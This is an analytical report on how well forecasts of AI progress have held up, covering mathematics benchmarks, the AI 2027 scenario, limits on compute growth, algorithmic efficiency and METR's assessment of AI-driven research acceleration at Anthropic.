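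According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. It is debatable whether AI solved the problem or helped a person solve it, but either way the solution came 28 years before the survey's median date.

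A median of 2054 doesn't rule out a solution by 2026. If the yearly chance of a solution were constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% after 30 years, the chance of a solution in the first two years would be about 4.5%. The researchers' median was badly wrong, but this one event can't show that it was unreasonable to give an early solution a small chance.

In August and September 2025, experts on the LEAP panel forecast a similar event, giving AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). They disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027, partly because he expected problems that need new ideas to be much harder for AI than hard problems with known answers.

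Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years before the survey. If that rate continued and AI contributed to every solution, the chance of at least one would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were almost the same as these. They may have reached their figures in another way, but those forecasts allowed for little speed-up from AI over the next five years.

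### Forecasts that ran too fast

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared events with their team's own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that the world was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which put events about two to five months behind the scenario sixteen months after its publication. If that pace held, something the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029.

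That is a small error for such a detailed forecast, though the team was assessing its own work and had presented 2027 as the most likely year, not its median. Parts of the scenario were too slow. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then, according to Todd. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

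In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion from data on how AI performs inside companies. He compares the length of research task that AI at OpenAI completes 80% of the time with the lengths forecast in *AI 2027* and by extending METR's trend. From June to October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than in either forecast. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and so leave out much of the mess of real work.

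Naam and Todd can both be right, because most forecasters underestimated AI's time horizon on METR's own tasks, while people who used that horizon to measure ordinary research work overestimated what AI could do in that work.

Todd found that AI company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18. If longer forecasts were delayed in the same proportion, an event they expected in three years could take up to nine, but nobody can check this yet. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Optimists did well on mathematics, where Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the recent progress.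 Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Forecasters sometimes push a predicted date back shortly before the event happens. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a question about when an AI system will solve a Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal (*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve...*, 2024). The median date was December 2033 in January 2025, August 2035 in August 2025, and December 2035 in June 2026. The probability of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to about 27%.

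Only 14 to 18 people had answered, so a few newcomers could have caused the shift to later dates. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis makes the later dates look like a move in the wrong direction, though it isn't conclusive because Claude worked with a mathematician and no journal has published the result. The same event counts as a success under LEAP's wording but not under Metaculus's, so a forecaster's record can depend on a few words in the question.

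### How errors grew with distance

These forecasts went wrong early. Steinhardt's forecasters missed the MATH score by 37 points within a year, and Todd's figure for FrontierMath was out of date four months after he joined the panel. Limiting forecasts to three years ahead would not have prevented these errors.

The errors in dates grew roughly in proportion to how far ahead the forecasts were. Counting from August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath after about 16 months and 97% after about 64. AI reached 32% within four months and 94% after 13, so in both cases progress was at least four times as fast as he had forecast. Steinhardt's forecasters were wrong by a similar factor. In less than 11 months, AI came close to a score they had expected after 46.

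A wrong growth rate produces this pattern, as in the trend term of Farmer and Lafond's formula. But the pattern is weaker outside MATH and FrontierMath, tests on which AI improved unusually fast. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to take about twice as long to reach three hours as it did.

Short-range forecasts that nothing dramatic would happen did well. On clearthis and Caracoa's Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining...*, the median forecast of 73 users in November 2024 was a 1% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of June 2025, and no AI system did. Todd and most other forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

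Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks, with accurate forecasters among both the most and the least worried.

### Choosing which questions to score

Scoring forecasts early makes the predicted dates look too late. Suppose forecasters make 100 perfectly calibrated forecasts of different breakthroughs, each with a median of five years, and each breakthrough has the same chance of happening every year until it does. After one year, about 13 of the breakthroughs will have happened, all at least four years before the median date, and the other 87 will still be open. Anyone who counts only the breakthroughs that have happened will conclude that forecasters always expect progress too late.

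Early scoring affects the mathematics results in particular. People noticed the forecasts about Millennium problems because AI solved one, and they pay less attention to breakthroughs that remain as distant as forecasters expected. Early scoring doesn't affect questions with a fixed deadline, such as the MATH score in June 2022 or the share of work done with AI at the end of 2025. Those forecasts were mostly too low as well, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

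Unresolved questions can distort the results of a formal tournament in the same way. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines between six months and more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had a clear answer by June 2023. A question with a six-year deadline could be among those 69 only if something had settled it early.

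The choice of subject also affects how accurate forecasters appear. They like benchmarks because the results are precise, but benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, programming and exam questions, where AI has improved fastest. In a tournament about household robots or managing people, forecasters might have been too optimistic, as they were about hydrogen and carbon capture in the XPT. Todd's scorecard has only five formal forecasts. The outcomes of three fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts were about benchmarks.

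The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

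## What happens to forecasts if compute growth slows?

Most forecasts of AI capabilities assume that training compute will keep growing at about its recent rate. That assumption has failed before, when the very fast growth of 2012 to 2017 slowed.

### How *AI in 2030* gets from compute to skills

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, describes what to expect if nothing slows. It first extrapolates the growth in training compute, which has been four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The largest models of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. The cluster to train one would cost around $200 billion, and the training run would draw about 10 gigawatts (GW), more than all but the largest power plants produce.

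The forecast of a thousandfold increase in training compute, to 10²⁹ FLOP, could still hold if growth slowed somewhat. It implies a starting point of about 10²⁶ FLOP, but Grok 4 had already used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ by July 2025. From there, growth of 2.9-fold a year would be enough to reach 10²⁹ by mid-2030.

The second step is to forecast benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI took the models that had the best score when they were released, and rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect result as 1. It then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores over time and extended it. If scores follow these curves, AI would solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026 and RE-Bench, a set of research programming tasks that take people about eight hours, in 2027. It could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027.

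Training compute doesn't appear in these curves. Their slopes reflect the growth in compute, data and methods during the years Epoch AI fitted, so the forecasts depend on that growth continuing, but nobody can use the curves to calculate how far a date would move if it didn't. Epoch AI instead argues that compute is the main limit on progress, because the most useful new methods are those that let developers use more compute, and because finding them probably takes compute too. The statistical link is looser than this argument suggests, since training compute accounts for only about 45% of the variation in models' scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

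The method also needs existing progress to extend. *AI in 2030* notes that AI had shown little improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help, and says only that AI might plausibly do this before 2030. FrontierMath scores did have a trend to extend, but they rose faster than the fitted curve and reached 94% by September 2026. That forecast was too cautious even though compute kept growing, so such forecasts can fail for reasons other than an error in the compute forecast.

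### Power, chips and data

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether limits on electric power, chip manufacturing, and data, or unavoidable delays within a training run, would keep training compute from continuing to grow fourfold a year. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, about twice the figure in *AI in 2030*.

Power and chips looked like the tightest limits. According to The Decoder, the study projected that a training run with a local power supply could draw 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and one spread over several regions 2 to 45 GW. The 10 GW in *AI in 2030* exceeds the local range, so developers would have to train a single model in several places at once. Google has already reported using more than one data centre to train Gemini Ultra. Chip production depends on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, which joins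 processors and memory into one unit.

So far, companies have kept building larger data centres. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post predicting weaker growth after that year, gives a similar figure. It compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 faster chips due at an OpenAI site in Texas in 2026. That would be about a 160-fold increase in computing power over four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Both rates are below the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

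Longer training runs have made up part of the difference, with their length growing about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's 90% interval for when they will reach the nine-month limit is 2025 to 2029. If total compute grows fivefold a year and only run length stops growing, compute would still grow about 3.6-fold a year. Run length may have stopped growing already, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months.

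Text written by people could run out too. The public stock is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, and training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, so a frontier run could use all of it before 2030. Developers can still use images, video and model-generated text. To train its R1 reasoning model, for example, DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of problems from people to generate trillions of tokens. Generated text works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. A shortage of human text might therefore slow progress on other skills even if total training compute kept growing.

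The least familiar limit is the time chips spend waiting for data. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. Adding chips makes each step faster only up to a point, after which moving numbers between chips takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this becomes a problem beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a fifth of the amount forecast for 2030, and makes further scaling practically impossible at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Developers might raise both limits by having the model process much more text in each step, so that training needs fewer steps.

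### Longer construction times

In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho instead expect a slowdown because larger projects take longer to build. The table shows their estimates of the lead time, from planning an AI model to releasing it, for different amounts of computing hardware.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
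|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, every tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this until around 2035, which means average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

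The size of the effect is uncertain. The same article elsewhere uses eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and describes four months as plausible. Some projects are also far faster than the table suggests. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

A longer wait doesn't slow growth by itself. If a company orders a factory five years before it needs the chips, they arrive on time. Edelman and Ho's argument depends on investors refusing to order that early. They expect investors to see how much money one expansion makes before paying for the next, so each delay adds to the last.

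Anthropic's recent borrowing is evidence against this. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of which investors arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, and about $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

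Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are last in line for repayment. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But Broadcom and Google both profit from the AI boom, so a collapse in demand would hurt them and Anthropic at the same time.

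Spending has also grown faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This doesn't refute Edelman and Ho's forecast, which mostly concerns later years. They also expected training compute to keep growing fivefold for another year or two even if total compute slowed, which developers could achieve by giving training a larger share of their chips.

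### Running out of other people's chips

Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only while they use a small part of it. In 2025 the largest runs used about 2.5% of the AI computing capacity installed worldwide. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant. If total capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest runs grow fivefold a year without getting longer, their share of capacity doubles every year and reaches 80% in 2030.

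The world's supply of compute limits how long AI companies can sustain their current growth. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If the two companies started with a combined 20% share and both grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's total kept tripling each year, they would need about 80% of it within five years.

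After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres. Companies are already spending close to $1 trillion a year on this, almost 1% of world output. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, that spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling alone would take it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of what the world produces today. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

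Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for most of the data center construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in mid-2026 they were on track to be investing more than their operations bring in by the third quarter. They can borrow the difference, as Anthropic has, but their borrowing can't double every year for long. This limit on funding seems the strongest reason to expect compute growth to slow by about 2030. Compute could still grow, because even a constant budget buys new and better chips every year.

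Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training. In Ord's figures, cited earlier, the number of tokens models write per task rose about 100,000-fold over METR's trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

*AI in 2030* argues that inference won't crowd out training. A better-trained model needs less compute to give an equally good answer, and ten times more training compute can replace roughly ten times more inference compute. A company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could therefore get the same results with 10 units of each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. This is a good reason to expect training and inference to grow together over several years. In any one quarter, though, a company with too few chips may use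 them to serve paying customers rather than to train a model that won't earn anything until next year.

### Pauses

Governments or developers could also slow training on purpose. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend. The effect on forecasts would depend on which activities stop.

Suppose training compute is growing fivefold a year, and a developer stops training for one of the next three years. If it keeps buying chips during the pause, it can still finish the three years with a run 125 times as large as today's. If it also stops buying chips, its final run will be only 25 times as large, and it will stay a year behind the original trend. A short pause in training therefore delays particular models without changing the long-run trend much, while a limit on new data centres or on the size of training runs would change the trend.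 If only one company paused, its rivals would keep advancing, so the pause would affect forecasts about that company more than forecasts about AI in general.

### A formula linking compute to task length

None of this says how much a slowdown would delay particular capabilities. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated it for METR's task time horizon. They begin with

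Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F stands for whatever relationship turns effective compute into a time horizon. If e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then

growth of Y = e × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. Halving it turns fivefold growth a year into 2.2-fold growth, the square root of five.

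Next, they need to know what makes algorithms improve. They assume that developers find better methods by running experiments, and that finding them gets harder as methods improve:

growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

E is the compute that developers use for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much it helps to run larger experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For A to grow at a constant rate, the top and bottom of the fraction have to rise at the same rate, so β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. If E stops growing, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls towards zero.

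Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a company's research compute, so C and E grow at the same rate. This gives

growth of Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so the ratio of the horizon's growth rate to that of compute, e × (1 + λ/β), must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the horizon.

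Their estimate of e is about 0.454, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If methods stay the same, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 10^0.454, or 2.8, times as long. If experiments also get ten times the compute and methods have time to improve, the horizon becomes 7.7 times as long. In that second case, compute would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year for the horizon to double every seven months, which is close to the measured growth rates.

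### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, plotting horizons against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line as long as the methods stay the same. Different methods should give lines with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes that the developer trained in much the same way.

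The Llama horizons come from running METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. The Qwen horizons are inferred from benchmark scores. A single slope was fitted to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. This slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for the different starting levels.

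The largest models fell below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the larger ones had too little data for their size. To correct for this, the researchers used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate each model's loss, then the compute needed to reach that loss with the best balance of model size and data. Using this figure instead raised the R² to 0.949.

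Some levelling off remained, and a curve that bends downwards fitted even better, with an R² of 0.972. If returns to compute are shrinking, a slowdown would cause longer delays. With that curve, the slowdown delays AI reaching one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, Llama and Qwen, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It also checks only half of the forecasting model, because it shows how training compute affects the horizon when methods stay fixed but provides no evidence that methods improve more slowly when developers have less compute for experiments.

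### How far the dates would move

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes about 5.1 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, AI would get there in 35 months, in October 2028. If compute growth had halved immediately, each doubling would take 14 months, and AI would get there in 71 months, in October 2031.

A slowdown that starts later costs less, because it affects only the remaining part of the journey:

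delay = (1/r − 1) × time still needed on the old trend when the slowdown starts

where r is the new growth rate of compute divided by the old one. If growth halves (r = ½) after two years, 11 months of the original 35 are left, so the delay is 11 months instead of 36.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute keeps growing at about the old rate until around 2028 and then slows. Their model predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay at 80% is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth has to happen after 2028.

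The two delays fit the formula above if r is roughly one third. The assumed slowdown would then reduce the growth of OpenAI's research compute from more than threefold a year to about 1.5-fold, which is about what better chips alone would provide if spending barely rose.

The projected delays are now partly out of date. If the best 50% horizon was about 16 hours in May 2026, the most METR can measure reliably, doubling every seven months would bring it to a working month by spring 2028. A slowdown at the start of 2028 would then delay one-month tasks by less than a year, rather than the projected four years. The 80% horizon passed three hours in April 2026. On the same trend, it would reach a working month in the second half of 2029, or a little over three years later with the slowdown. A slowdown in 2028 now matters mainly for highly reliable work and for tasks much longer than a month.

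### How much depends on the assumptions

The link between compute and better methods is the least certain part of the model. The next table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from five hours to a working month if compute growth halves immediately. The second row is calculated from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, and the third uses their estimate for a model that includes researchers.

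| What drives better methods | Fall in the horizon's growth rate | Months to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| (Compute growth doesn't slow) | None | 35 |
| Neither compute nor staff; methods improve at the old rate | 26% | 48 |
| Compute and human researchers, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 45% | 64 |
| Compute alone | 50% | 71 |

The delay therefore ranges from 13 months to three years, depending on a relationship that nobody has measured well. Even the 3.5-fold estimate has a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. Researchers can't infer this relationship from the past trend, because AI companies' compute, budgets and staff all grew exponentially at the same time, and a horizon that grew in proportion to any one of them would look much the same.

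Including human researchers changes the result only slightly because companies hire slowly. AI systems that do research could change it much more. With the numbers behind the third row, research work would have to grow almost sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to offset a slowdown in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. The main version of the model rules this out by assuming that compute is the only limit on better methods.

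Tom Davidson disputes that assumption in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough note. He considers whether AI could improve AI algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. He calls the need for large experiments one of the strongest objections to this possibility, but ultimately doesn't find it convincing. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecasts would hold only until such a process began.

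The forecast of compute is also uncertain. Edelman and Ho based their 2025 extrapolation on OpenAI's spending growing 2.2-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. OpenAI also expects its data centres to draw at least about 10 GW in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

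These plans end just before the slowdown in the projection that Whitfill and colleagues used, so they aren't evidence for or against that slowdown. They still matter for the forecast dates, because if compute growth falls to a third of its old rate, each year that companies postpone the slowdown brings later milestones forward by two years.

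## What happens to forecasts when progress does not come from more training compute?

OpenAI released GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-4.5 and probably trained it with less compute, yet GPT-5 was ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about a year's worth of progress. Ho and colleagues found a gain of 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, an improvement of this size should take about 26 times as much compute, which developers would need two years to reach if training compute grew fivefold a year. A forecast based only on each model's training compute would probably have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

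GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. According to an October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, recent gains had come largely without larger training runs.

Much of the change came with reasoning models. Training compute doesn't include the inference these models use to write long chains of steps. It does include the reinforcement learning behind them, but at first developers could greatly increase that without making the total much larger. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a model's training compute. Ten times as much raises the total by 9%, and a hundred times as much roughly doubles it. Another factor of ten would multiply the total by more than five. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, developers can't keep scaling it up without greatly increasing the total.

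The ECI was still rising at the new rate two years after the first reasoning models, although a forecaster could reasonably have expected the faster progress to be brief for the reason above.

### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

Compute-based forecasts attribute any progress that does not come from more training compute to algorithmic efficiency. Researchers estimate this efficiency by measuring how much models improved and subtracting the improvement that extra training compute would explain. The remainder can include gains from better data, reinforcement learning and longer answers.

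The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency growth at threefold a year. Other estimates are about sixfold, and the highest range from 16-fold to 60-fold. Over three years, threefold annual growth multiplies efficiency by 27, and 60-fold growth multiplies it by 216,000. A three-year forecast of effective compute therefore depends far more on which estimate is used than on the remaining uncertainty about training compute.

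Some of the disagreement comes from not knowing how much compute contributes to progress. On Ho and colleagues' index, the best models improved each year as much as they would have from a 26-fold increase in compute alone. Compute grew about fivefold a year, which leaves about fivefold for efficiency. But the 26-fold figure uses the average gain from extra compute across three Llama families. Using only the family that gained least leaves 18-fold growth for efficiency, and using only the one that gained most leaves threefold. The same calculation can therefore give almost any figure from the low estimate up to the bottom of the highest range.

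The estimates also measure different things. The low ones mostly come from pre-training, where researchers measure how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same loss. That measure misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. The highest estimates track the smallest amount of training compute anyone has used to match an earlier model's score. Developers of small models can catch up quickly by training them on text generated by larger models, as Microsoft did with Phi.

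To predict how soon small companies could reproduce today's best model, a regulator should use an estimate of this catching-up. The same estimate would probably exaggerate progress if used to forecast the best model of 2029, because that model will have no stronger one to learn from.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If better methods drive much of the progress, a forecaster needs to know what produces those methods. AI systems may now contribute, since developers use them to write code and help with experiments. Outsiders had little direct evidence of how much this helps until 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which gives the results of an investigation inside that one company.

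METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

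The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this against everything else they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

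METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup in Anthropic's progress. Compute could still have kept growing at its old rate and contributing as much as it did before. But someone who forecast Anthropic's progress from compute alone in October 2025 would have expected about half of what followed, even if they had predicted compute exactly.

A marked speed-up in AI progress is surprising because research usually has diminishing returns and AI progress has depended on growing compute. It would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input, and METR suggests this could be AI's own work. METR staff guess, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

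Anthropic's employees make much larger claims. In informal Slack polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

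A simple formula shows how large that difference could be. Suppose the pace of research depends equally on staff work and on compute for experiments:

pace = √(staff work × experiment compute)

If every researcher became 12 times as productive and compute stayed the same, research would go 3.5 times as fast. This is still higher than METR's estimate, so either the employees overstated their gains or research depends more on compute than the formula assumes.

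The amount of code merged gives another rough check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original study of time horizons, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output under every economic model he tried. He presents this as his own view and notes that others at METR disagree. For example, if research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles output. But Kwa assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the gain is smaller.

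### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can properly check the result. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

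Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

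Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private ones. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

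Progress that comes from better training methods is harder for outsiders to forecast than progress from compute, because companies can keep their methods secret. Outsiders can estimate a company's compute reasonably well, since large data centres need land, power and chips. The more progress depends on methods, the less outsiders know about the current rate of progress, which they need to extrapolate.

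The size of the acceleration also depends on which models one counts. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of analysis. The estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's scores may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may train its models less narrowly for benchmarks than other developers do, in which case the higher figure could be the better one.

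The unreleased models also affect the evidence for acceleration. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models that METR added. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, argues that the internal models rule out an explanation that the public models alone would allow, which is that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept its old pace.

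dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a mixture of the two also fits. In this version, scores jumped with Mythos and then rose at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The choice makes only a moderate difference to an extrapolation. Over the next three years, a rate of 1.63 produces 4.9 years of progress at the old pace, and a rate of 1.9 produces 5.7.

A more serious objection concerns the cause of the speed-up. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of notes begun in 2024, compared companies' separate records on Epoch AI's ordinary index. The overall frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled with reasoning models. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, and the frontier as a whole didn't speed up twice.

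OpenAI's rate of improvement can't have doubled because AI was doing the research, since the coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough to do it. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling should have a different explanation. Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning a year later. If so, a forecaster should expect its models to keep improving at the new rate, without further acceleration.

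This explanation fits the public data well, and METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 gives it some support. It has to assume a delay, because Anthropic had been selling a reasoning model since February 2025. METR also saw private data on reinforcement learning and on how Anthropic's staff use AI, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The redactions prevent anyone else from judging whether that data answers the objection.

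Even a real doubling might not apply to all kinds of work. AECI measures tasks whose results a computer or a language model can mark, and METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's at the higher end. Todd thinks Anthropic's is better for detecting whether AI is speeding up its own development, because coding and agent skills matter most for that.

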